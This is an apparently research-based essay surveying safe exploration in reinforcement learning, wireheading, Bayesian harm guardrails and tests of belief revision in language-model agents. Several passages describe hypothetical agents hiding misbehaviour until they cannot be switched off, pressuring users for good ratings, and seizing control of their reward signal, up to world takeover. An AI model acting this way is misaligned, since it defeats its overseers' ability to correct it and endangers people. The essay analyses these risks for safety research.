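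The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the earlier guarantee holds for all payoffs at once, including payoffs equal to the probability of moving into a particular set of states. The agent's states therefore stay close to those the mentor would have reached. If the agent's total probability of straying is δ, it loses at most about δT in reward. Regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or T^(5/6) for n = 2.

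Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor. In exchange, it can handle infinitely many states and does not have to compute a posterior.

### Planning for the worst

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, called Mentee, that explores only by deferring to a mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching. They tested it in a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better, on average over 20 runs, than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps.

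Mentee explores safely, but its own plans might not be safe. It maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, so if those beliefs are wrong about an untried action, it can take that action and end up in a state it cannot recover from.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) changes how the agent plans. The agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. Suppose a controller has three models with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A new dosing schedule has an expected reward of 0.9 under the first two models and 0 under the third, while the familiar schedule has an expected reward of 0.6 under all three. With β = 0.95, the controller considers only the first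 two models and picks the new schedule. With β = 0.99, it must also consider the third, which lowers the new schedule's worst case to 0, so it keeps the familiar one.

The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by drawing one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, then calculating how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

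Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, designers can set β high enough to make it as unlikely as they like that the agent causes the event before the mentor has. The designers do not have to describe the event to the agent or even think of it.

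An agent can avoid a disaster that nobody has specified. Suppose its models include one that is identical to the true world except that every reward is zero after the disaster. Until the disaster happens, this model predicts everything as well as the true one does, so no evidence can count against it relative to the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps this model among those it considers, so any plan that would cause the disaster looks worthless to it.

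The same reasoning leads the agent to avoid unprecedented events that would be welcome. In the example with β = 0.99, the controller rejects the better schedule even though it assigns a 98% probability to that schedule being better. This is a serious drawback in a system meant to test hypotheses by acting, because many informative experiments are ones that nobody has run, and the agent leaves those to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 work by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Lowering β makes their agent less pessimistic but also weakens the protection. The exact method is intractable in general, though they suggest that workable approximations might keep its benefits.

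### When the helper is wrong, slow or absent

All these guarantees depend on the helper. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it. If the advisor opens the solvent valve even once in a million rounds, that assumption fails and the agent's check no longer rules out opening the valve. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees measure the agent against its mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe in each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps, and an agent that only matches this record has zero regret. They reply that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better not to use such a system at all.

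A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine proposes it. For example, an operator who would never think of opening three particular valves in a certain order might still approve an agent's plan to do so. Cohen and colleagues therefore have the mentor choose the action rather than approve or veto the agent's choice.

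In all these models, the mentor responds within the same step. If the operator at the water plant takes six hours to reply, the controller's four-hour limit will already have passed. Waiting is then a consequential decision, and none of the proofs covers it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not be available at all. They suggest that an agent might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person does after food poisoning, but their model does not include this.

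### Danger that looks familiar

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared spots by size would wrongly apply what it had learned about one to the other. They argue that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only a reliable measure of how far a new situation is from those on record, not the description itself.

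Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They also assume that the agent can observe the whole state of the world. The blocked pipe at the water plant violates this assumption because the readings look just like those from an ordinary day with low chlorine. The controller would find plenty of similar cases on record and raise the dose without asking for help.

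Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent, which don't measure similarity, instead need the true world to be among their hypotheses. If no hypothesis includes a blocked pipe, planning for the worst hypothesis doesn't protect against a blocked pipe.

### The number of questions

The bounds for large state spaces are also too weak to be of much practical use. The table uses the 2025 rate, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), without constants or logarithmic factors.

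| Dimensions (n) | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

With ten sensor readings and one decision per second, the share would take about 300 trillion years to fall to 10%. These are upper limits for the worst case, so an agent in a well-behaved plant might need far fewer questions, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds barely improve on constant supervision when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They trace the problem to the number of questions needed to cover a space of many dimensions, and note that work from 2012 on worlds without traps had the same exponent. They expect that starting the agent with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly.

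Kosoy's bound does not depend on dimension, but its constants are large. Consider an example with ten hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor who picks a best action at least a tenth of the time, and recoverable mistakes that lose the equivalent of about nine rounds' reward. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing in this example until the horizon exceeds about 460 million steps. The parameters also have to suit a horizon chosen in advance.

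## Whether the system that learns should also act

A learner that asks for help still acts alone whenever it does not ask. A more drastic precaution is to have one system learn about the world while a person or a separate program decides what to do. The learning system then loses whatever it would have gained by acting and experiencing the results, which some leading researchers in reinforcement learning think is a great deal.

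### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data, and that learning from human judgement limits how good they can become. If an expert rates a system's cake recipes before anyone bakes them, the system can only learn to write recipes that the expert already thinks are good, whereas people who eat the cake can report whether they liked it. Similarly, they argue, a system that had learned to reason from people 300 years ago might have thought about physics in Newtonian terms, and getting beyond Newton took experiments. They write that an agent without its own contact with the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

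One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

Outside mathematics, somebody has to decide what to reward the agent for. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from measurements. If a user types "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. The agent learns mostly from the measurements, and a small amount of human feedback keeps the reward in line with what the user wants.

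Silver and Sutton see safety benefits in letting a system that learns also act. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails, and it can notice that its behaviour is distressing people and change it. People can also correct a bad reward by trial and error. For example, they could change the reward of an agent told to make paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources. Physical experiments such as drug trials also take time, which may limit how fast such systems improve themselves. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that stop reasoning in human ways may be harder to interpret.

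These benefits are real but conditional. Noticing distress helps if the damage is gradual and reversible, but it would not have helped the controller that opened the solvent valve. The slow pace of physical experiments restrains only agents that need them. AlphaProof did not, and Dreamer 4 practised inside its own world model.

### Byrnes's reply

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) that the plan for the reward would fail.

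Some of Byrnes's objections concern specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want. If "steps taken" means steps registered by a wearable tracker, the agent can earn reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can pressure the user to give good feedback. Byrnes pictures the adjustable reward as a set of weights on perhaps 100 measurements, which the user tunes by pressing buttons marked "good" and "bad". If every setting of the weights would lead a very capable agent to do something dangerous, the user can't prevent this by changing the weights.

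Byrnes also expects goal misgeneralisation. An agent that plans ahead can't observe the reward for a plan it hasn't carried out, so it judges plans with a learned estimate, the value function. The estimate matches the reward in familiar situations but can differ from it in new ones, and an inventive planner finds new ones. Normally the reward arrives afterwards and corrects the estimate, but that would be too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward. Byrnes gives the human example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because their estimate of the whole plan is bad, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which in effect changes their own reward for drinking.

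*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that open-ended autonomous learning will bring another set of severe alignment problems. A system that keeps developing new ideas after training also keeps discovering new options, and its developers have never seen how it behaves when it has them.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well today. Developers train an agent, watch it, and if it misbehaves they switch it off, change the reward and try again. He thinks this will keep working until an agent plans well enough to anticipate being switched off. Such an agent would treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle, which it could avoid by looking well behaved. Earlier warning signs may not help, because developers would probably train them away and carry on.

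This is a serious problem for the claim that people can correct a bad reward as they go, since that claim assumes an agent that doesn't resist correction. But Byrnes is very confident about systems that nobody has built. He says that, without new techniques, one could be nearly certain that a kind-seeming agent of this type was pretending. He does not extend this to today's language models, which take most of their behaviour from human text. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though he says nobody knows what it is.

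### The box and the camera

Byrnes's examples leave open whether a careful enough designer could write a reward with no loopholes. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent could go wrong even if the reward measured exactly the right thing. Michael Cohen explains the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

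Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and is always right. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and at least two hypotheses fit:

- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model.
- The reward equals the number in front of the camera. He calls this the proximal model.

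In ordinary operation these two numbers are always the same. The two hypotheses therefore assign the same probability as each other to every observation, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them don't change, however much data the agent collects. The evidence can favour one hypothesis only after something comes between the box and the camera.

Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would arrange this, and act on the result, has six assumptions:

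1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking the box hypothesis vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Experiments that could separate the hypotheses cost it little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some of them would give it secure control of its reward, which probably means taking over the world.
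6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any game it is possible to win.

In a simple experiment, the agent holds up a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward is the number on the paper, which could not happen if the box hypothesis were true. The agent now knows that it can get the maximum reward forever by controlling what is in front of the camera, whatever happens to the world.

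Testing the camera hypothesis can be worthwhile for the agent even if it thinks the hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.001. Improving the world earns it a reward of 0.8 per round, and a permanent "1" in front of the camera would earn it 1 per round if the hypothesis were true. Learning the truth is then worth about 0.001 × 0.2 × T over T rounds. If the agent gives up one full round's reward of 1 to run the test, the expected gain exceeds that loss when T is more than 5,000, and over a million rounds it is 200 times as large. An agent that cares about only the next few rewards should not run the test.

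If an agent put a number in front of the camera for a day, people would switch it off, so Cohen expects a capable agent to do nothing conspicuous until people can't stop it. It would also never finish protecting its reward, because raising its chance of keeping the reward from 1 − 10^−6 to 1 − 10^−7 is still an improvement. Cohen writes in an article for The Decoder that more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will damage the camera, but people need some of that energy to grow food.

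The agent's conclusion in this story is fully warranted, because it considered the serious alternatives, ran a test that could separate them, and updated correctly on the result. Better hypothesis testing makes this agent more dangerous, because the agent is more likely to discover a fact its designers would prefer it not to act on.

#### Where the assumptions fail

This argument does not apply to a chess program, because assumption 3 fails. "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a planet with a computer on it that scores chess games, and the program can do almost nothing to test the difference by moving pawns. The argument also does not apply to an agent that cares only about the very near future, because experiments would use up too much of that time. Assumption 5 would fail for an agent in a sufficiently secure enclosure, and Cohen says he has designed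 an agent that violates assumption 2.

The operators could try to teach the agent that paper does not count by holding some up to the camera and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". But the agent can then adopt the hypothesis that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original, but it still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the agent discard the camera hypothesis from the start, and would like somebody to investigate this.

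Researchers call this sort of interference wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary reward hacking by the remedy it needs. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better description of the goal, while wireheading requires a design that prevents the agent from gaining control of its own reward signal. The adjustable reward that Silver and Sutton propose is a way to improve the description, but the agent could still gain control of the signal.

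*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a design meant to remove the incentive to wirehead. The agent uses the reward as evidence about a hidden utility function and tries to increase that utility. The design also limits which actions the agent may take. The limit refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so nobody has to list the actions that count as wireheading, but the protection seems to be only as good as those beliefs.

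### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Critics of this kind of argument say it misdescribes reinforcement learning. In "Reward is not the optimization target", an essay discussed in the Hear This Idea interview, Alex Turner argues that training uses reward to select among policies, and that the selected policy need not represent reward or want it. The interviewer compares training to breeding dogs. If a breeder always breeds from the dog that does a trick best, later dogs will do the trick well without having to know that anyone was choosing.

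Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal while doing them. A system that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Even if nobody calls that observation a "reward", it still guides the agent's choices, and the agent could tamper with it. Cohen also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to get reward. He agrees that a chess program simply wants to win, and describes that as a very strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis.

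Humans are a difficult case for Cohen's argument, because evolution selected us for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on lives that have been lived, so it has not had time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a world model can test a policy in situations that have never occurred and reject any policy that would miss an unusual source of reward.

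The reply is persuasive for agents that keep learning their goal while they work, which is the kind Silver and Sutton want. It is less persuasive for a system whose policy is fixed after training and which receives no further rewards. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings, but a designer might accept those limits.

Experiments so far address only part of this. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a standard training algorithm, to train agents on a reward for relieving simulated needs, with the total reward provably capped. In both tasks, the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more. Training can therefore produce agents that pursue the signal and neglect the task. But these agents missed the best available policy, so they were not the rational planners Cohen assumes, and their behaviour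 is little evidence of whether such a planner would run the test with the paper.

### Scientist AI

If the danger comes from a system that learns about the world in order to achieve a goal in it, one answer is to build a system that learns but does not choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, including Cohen, proposed such a system in 2025, called Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates explanations of the data and gives each a probability, and an inference program, which uses all of the explanations to answer questions. Its designers hope that it could speed up research and also check the actions of other AI systems.

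To answer a question, the system works out the answer under each hypothesis and averages the answers, weighted by the hypotheses' posterior probabilities. At the water plant, the probability of low chlorine was 0.69 after one "low" hand sample. The system would put the probability that a second, independent sample reads "low" at 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65. A system that kept only the most probable hypothesis would answer 0.9. The Scientist AI would not order the sample or change the dose.

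Cohen's argument hardly applies to this design if the system has no goals. Such a system would have no stream of reward to secure, and it would treat the source of its training data only as one more thing to explain. But the definition does not establish whether training on a huge scale would produce a system without goals.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If only the correct theory predicts that an action will do harm, averaging the theories' predictions can make the action look safe. A more cautious approach is to use the highest risk that any theory predicts, but then one implausible theory could block every action. They propose a compromise that takes into account both how plausible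 each theory is and how much harm it predicts.

Write D for the data so far, x for the situation and the proposed action, and H = 1 for the event that harm occurs. The guardrail looks for the cautious theory τ̃ that maximises

P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D),

which is the theory's posterior probability times the risk it predicts. It then uses the risk under that theory as its estimate, and rejects the action if the estimate is above a set limit. Under conditions given below, there is with probability 1 some number of observations N after which

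P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D),

where τ* is the true theory. In words, the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

With enough data, the true theory, τ*, becomes and remains the most probable one. The posterior of τ̃ is then no higher than that of τ*, so τ̃ can win the comparison only if it predicts at least as much harm.

Suppose an agent at the water plant proposes a new dosing schedule, and the guardrail's limit is 5%. It has three theories about what the schedule would do.

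| Theory | Risk of harm | Posterior now | Product now | Posterior after tests | Product after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule is safe | 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.0009 | 0.95 | 0.0010 |
| It overdoses in cold weather | 4% | 0.12 | 0.0048 | 0.049 | 0.0020 |
| It releases lead from old pipes | 60% | 0.03 | 0.0180 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

At first, the lead theory has the largest product, so the estimate is 60% and the guardrail rejects the schedule. A guardrail that used the average risk over the three theories, 2.4%, would have approved it. Engineers then run treated water through old pipe in a workshop and find almost no lead. The lead theory drops to 0.001, the cold-weather theory has the largest product, and the guardrail approves the schedule with an estimate of 4%.

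If the lead theory is true and the workshop results were a fluke, the guardrail has approved an action with a 60% risk. This can happen under the theorem because the true theory is not yet the most probable one. The theorem guarantees that such mistakes eventually stop, but it does not give N, so nobody can tell from it whether the plant has reached that point.

The result also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, so a guardrail with no theory involving lead will not warn of it. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, but an agent's own actions usually change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues derive another form of the bound for data that don't meet this condition. They add that tighter bounds are generally less certain to hold. Computing the posterior for a realistic set of theories is also difficult, and they list imperfect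 estimates among the open problems.

The designers need not write down what counts as harm, but they need some process that produces data about it. The tampering problem in the example of the box and the camera could therefore recur. If the guardrail learns about harm from records, an agent might find unusual states of the world in which harm occurs but the records show none. Bengio and colleagues point out that their framework can represent such tampering.

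### Experiments are actions

A system that only answers questions still needs data, and records from observation alone often can't distinguish between the hypotheses that matter, so someone has to run experiments. If the system ranks the experiments and a technician always runs the top one, the system is in effect deciding which experiment to run. The most informative test may also be a terrible idea, as stopping the chlorine pump to check the sensor would have been.

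A guardrail could screen the experiments, but it would tend to reject those that most directly test whether an action is dangerous. Trying the new schedule on the town is the quickest way to find out whether it releases lead, but it would cause harm if the lead theory were true. The workshop pipes avoided this problem by providing evidence about the schedule without anyone trying it on the town. Where no such substitute exists, the guardrail may permanently reject a harmless action, as the pessimistic agents in the last section could.

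If learning and acting are separated, the system can propose any number of experiments, and people can approve routine ones, such as hand samples, in bulk and closely examine any that touch the supply. The design then doesn't rely on the system to treat the two kinds differently.

### Answers change what happens

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose officials ask a system how likely the town is to run out of water by evening. If it answers 5%, nobody worries, and the town runs out 5% of the time. If it answers 98%, people fill their bathtubs, and the town runs out 98% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second leaves less uncertainty about the outcome, so its average loss under the logarithmic score is 0.14 bits, compared with 0.29 for the first. Training the system to reduce its loss on outcomes it has influenced would therefore push it towards causing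 shortages, even though it can only answer questions.

One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and to score it only when nobody did. The system then gains nothing from its influence. The forecast is slightly less useful to the officials, because it describes a world in which nobody has seen it, and they have to judge for themselves how people will react to it.

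Cohen proposes a different remedy for systems that do receive rewards. He would seal the operator in an enclosure with the system and end each session before the operator leaves. The system can use what it learned in earlier sessions, but it cares only about reward in the present one. It might still flatter or mislead the operator to get a better rating, which Cohen calls bad but not a disaster, since the system has no reason to influence anything after the operator leaves. The approach requires a secure enclosure, and it limits the system's benefit to what one person can understand and carry out.

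### Learning more slowly

The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that AI systems that only advise, which he calls tool AIs, will lose out to agents. He argues that agents are more useful to their owners and should also learn better, because they can choose their own data and computations. Choosing which hydrants to sample on the water main, for example, cut the number of samples needed from a thousand to ten.

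But that saving came from choosing the questions. The technician could take the samples on the advice of a system that had no control over the water, and the search would still need only ten. Separating learning from acting slows the search, because each round waits for a person. The delay matters little over ten rounds, but AlphaProof's 100 million proofs would have been impossible if a person had had to submit each one. AlphaProof acted only on a proof checker, though, where a failed attempt harms nobody, so there was little reason for the separation. The hard cases are those where progress needs many rounds and each round could do harm.

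### The harm of doing nothing

A rule that rejects risky actions can also make things worse, because the situation may already be dangerous. In the plant's original choice, the probability that chlorine is low is 0.2. Suppose that leaving the dose alone does harm only if chlorine is low, with probability 0.3, and that raising it does harm only if chlorine is normal, with probability 0.06. The guardrail's estimate for raising the dose is 6%, above the 5% limit, so it rejects the change. If the plant then leaves the dose alone, it has taken the option with an estimate of 30%.

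This mistake is mathematically avoidable, because leaving the dose alone can count as an action with its own estimate, and the plant can compare the two. But both options are over the limit, so the guardrail can't simply reject both. And H records only whether harm occurred, so a slight overdose counts the same as an outbreak of disease. To choose sensibly, the guardrail would need to know how bad each kind of mistake would be, and if it weighs that and picks the better option, it is making the plant's decision.

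## Controlled tests of belief revision in language-model agents

Most of the learners described so far revise their beliefs by a written rule, so mathematicians can prove theorems about them. Language-model agents have no such rule. An agent may take a new result into account or ignore it, and researchers can only find out which by testing it on problems whose answers they already know.

Two sets of tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other, but they used different models and problems and measured different things. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents usually left some of their evidence unused and never revised a belief. Filbry and colleagues found that the best models they tested could update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

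### Turning traces into graphs

Ríos-García and colleagues built test environments in eight scientific domains. Four involve mostly routine procedures: simulating materials, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict the energies of crystals, and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra (as DENDRAL did), the ions dissolved in a solution, or the wiring of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule from ingredients that can be bought, falls between these two kinds.

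In the ion problem, for example, the agent can add reagents, run flame tests, measure acidity and filter out solids. A program calculates each outcome from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less for later ones. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react in similar ways.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. The second uses the structured tool calls that model providers offer. Over more than 25,000 runs, the best agents came close to the maximum score on routine tasks with clear instructions. On the hardest ion and spectra problems, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

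Ríos-García and colleagues also turned 626 ReAct traces into graphs to examine how agents reached their answers, which scores don't capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces in two passes. It first marked where the agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, received evidence, interpreted a result or committed to an answer. It then linked these points, for instance a hypothesis to the test of it, or a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the graphs for patterns, counting a hypothesis with no link to a test as an untested claim and a result with no link to any later step as unused evidence.

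Suppose an agent at the water plant writes that the sensor has probably failed, orders a hand sample, receives the result "low", and orders a new sensor without mentioning the sample again. Its graph would link the hypothesis to the sample and the sample to the result, but would have no link from the result to any later step.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| No belief updated at any point | 71% |
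| Some evidence left unused | 68% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 53% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one case, an agent had to identify a molecule with the formula C18H14O2 and asked a tool for structures with that formula. The tool returned 20, including the right one, but the agent then guessed at structures one by one without using the list. Another agent proposed a structure and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote that this ruled the structure out, but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the same structure as its final answer.

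A third agent, running on GPT-4o, mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation of silicon. When a later run failed, it attributed the failure to the heating rate. It stated six hypotheses during the run and revised none of them.

Human chemists would work differently on different problems, testing for one ion after another in an unknown solution but searching many branches when planning a synthesis. The agents' graphs, however, had much the same shape in every domain, even when the problems were made larger.

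### Starting from an earlier run

To test whether a failing agent only needs a better start, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of an earlier run as though it were their own history. They used tasks that agents had solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, and collected successful and failed traces for each. A new agent then received either the first one or two steps of an old trace or all but the last one or two. The program reran the old tool calls, so the agent continued from the situation the trace had reached.

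Giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate at predicting crystal energies. In the ion, spectra and synthesis tasks, early steps didn't help, and the rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run. This later improvement is weak evidence about the agent's reasoning, because an agent one step from the end of a successful run already has nearly all the evidence it needs.

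Agents given nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time on the ion and spectra tasks, compared with at least 40% on the energy task. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that mistaken reasoning strongly anchors the agent. These success rates are probably the best evidence in their work that agents fail to revise their beliefs, since they don't depend on how anyone labelled the agents' text. But on the ion task, repeating the old tool calls also uses up the sample, so some agents may have failed because they had too little of it left to recover from the earlier mistakes.

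The same experiment measured reliability over repeated attempts. On the ion and spectra tasks, the chance that all attempts succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time will succeed five times in a row with probability 0.55^5, or about 5%, so a middling success rate is enough to explain the fall. The experiment also excluded tasks that agents always solved, which made a steep fall likely. A laboratory that needs five correct identifications in a row still has a problem, but that problem follows from the low success rate.

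### How much the 68% shows

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. An agent that uses each result with probability 0.95 will leave at least one unused in 64% of runs that produce 20 results. Longer runs give agents more chances to leave a result unused, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the best scores, also had the highest rate.

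The labelling rules also counted every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. This helps to explain the odd result that unused evidence was most common in the routine tasks, at 82%, compared with 60% in the tasks that required finding something hidden. An agent that saves a file and doesn't mention the confirmation message again has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an agent whose first plan works has no reason to update a belief, so some of the 71% are probably runs in which nothing needed revising.

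The labeller may also have missed links, and every missed link makes the agent look worse. Its instructions were to draw a link only where explicit text supported it and to leave out anything uncertain. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss the link between a result and the agent's use of it much later.

Human experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but they accepted almost every label, and two reviewers who each accepted a random 96% of the labels would agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that kappa is misleadingly low when one answer dominates, and they prefer an adjusted version, which gives 0.85. The experts also seem to have graded only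 the links the model had drawn, which is a more serious problem because the headline figure depends on missing links, and this check would reveal only false ones.

The rates for each model also vary more than the averages suggest:

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence left unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No belief updated at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |
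| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The last two rows show most directly what an agent does when evidence contradicts its hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it seems to have responded to contrary evidence more often than not, although one trace can contain both patterns. GPT-4o did each about equally often. These figures are rough, because a passage in the same appendix gives revision rates of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, and GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed output in 41% of its traces, which may have cut some of them short.

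The examples leave little doubt that agents sometimes disregard evidence they have just collected and even commented on. How often this happens when it matters is much less certain than the 68% figure suggests.

### Comparing models with an exact calculator

Filbry and colleagues asked models for numbers so that they would not have to label text. They first checked whether the numbers behave like probabilities. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bet on both outcomes at those prices, paying 0.35 and 0.88 for bets that each return 1 if they win, would spend 1.23 and get back exactly 1. Gamblers call a set of bets that loses whatever happens a Dutch book.

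The researchers tested each of three models on 30 such scenarios. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they could build a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. An agent whose scaffold splits its work among several conversations may therefore hold inconsistent beliefs, even if its answers within each conversation are consistent.

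They then tested updating in two games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps its own changing list of candidate animals, and the researchers ask it how well each one fits the answers so far. No outside source gives the right probabilities, so they tested whether the model was consistent with itself. They compared its beliefs with those Bayes' rule would produce from its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal.

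The other game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer at every step. Each world contains eight invented proteins with eight measurable properties, and six experiments that reveal something about them. The prompt gives the model the prior and the exact formulas for how likely each result is if a given protein is the hidden answer. The model can't remember anything useful from training, because the names and numbers are new. Each protein in each of the five worlds was the hidden answer once, for 40 runs in all.

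In both games, the researchers compared the model with two Bayesian calculators. One received the same evidence as the model, so any difference in their results came from how they updated their beliefs. The other chose its own experiments, so its lead over the model reflected both the model's bad updates and its badly chosen tests.

Models that had to state their probabilities at once did badly. By the end, the calculator that chose its own experiments gave the true answer, on average, a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than any of the five models did. In 20 Questions, the weaker models ended up giving the true animal almost no probability.

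The newer models improved greatly when they had time to reason first. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their errors fell close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the calculator throughout. They improved less in 20 Questions, where Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for about ten questions and the other models did less well.

In one example, four proteins start out equally likely, and an instrument measures one property as −1.47. For Xylocorein, the property has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, so the probability density at that reading is 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance is 0.81, which gives a density of 0.012. The densities for the other two proteins are practically zero. Bayes' rule therefore gives Xylocorein a probability of 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.

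Without reasoning, Gemma gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, which put them in the right order but was far from the right numbers. With reasoning, it wrote out the densities one at a time and answered 0.967 and 0.033. Models that reasoned still made occasional arithmetic slips or ran out of room before finishing. They also tended to keep checking a correct answer for thousands of words, which would use a lot of compute in an agent that updates after every experiment.

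### Reporting a simulation that never ran

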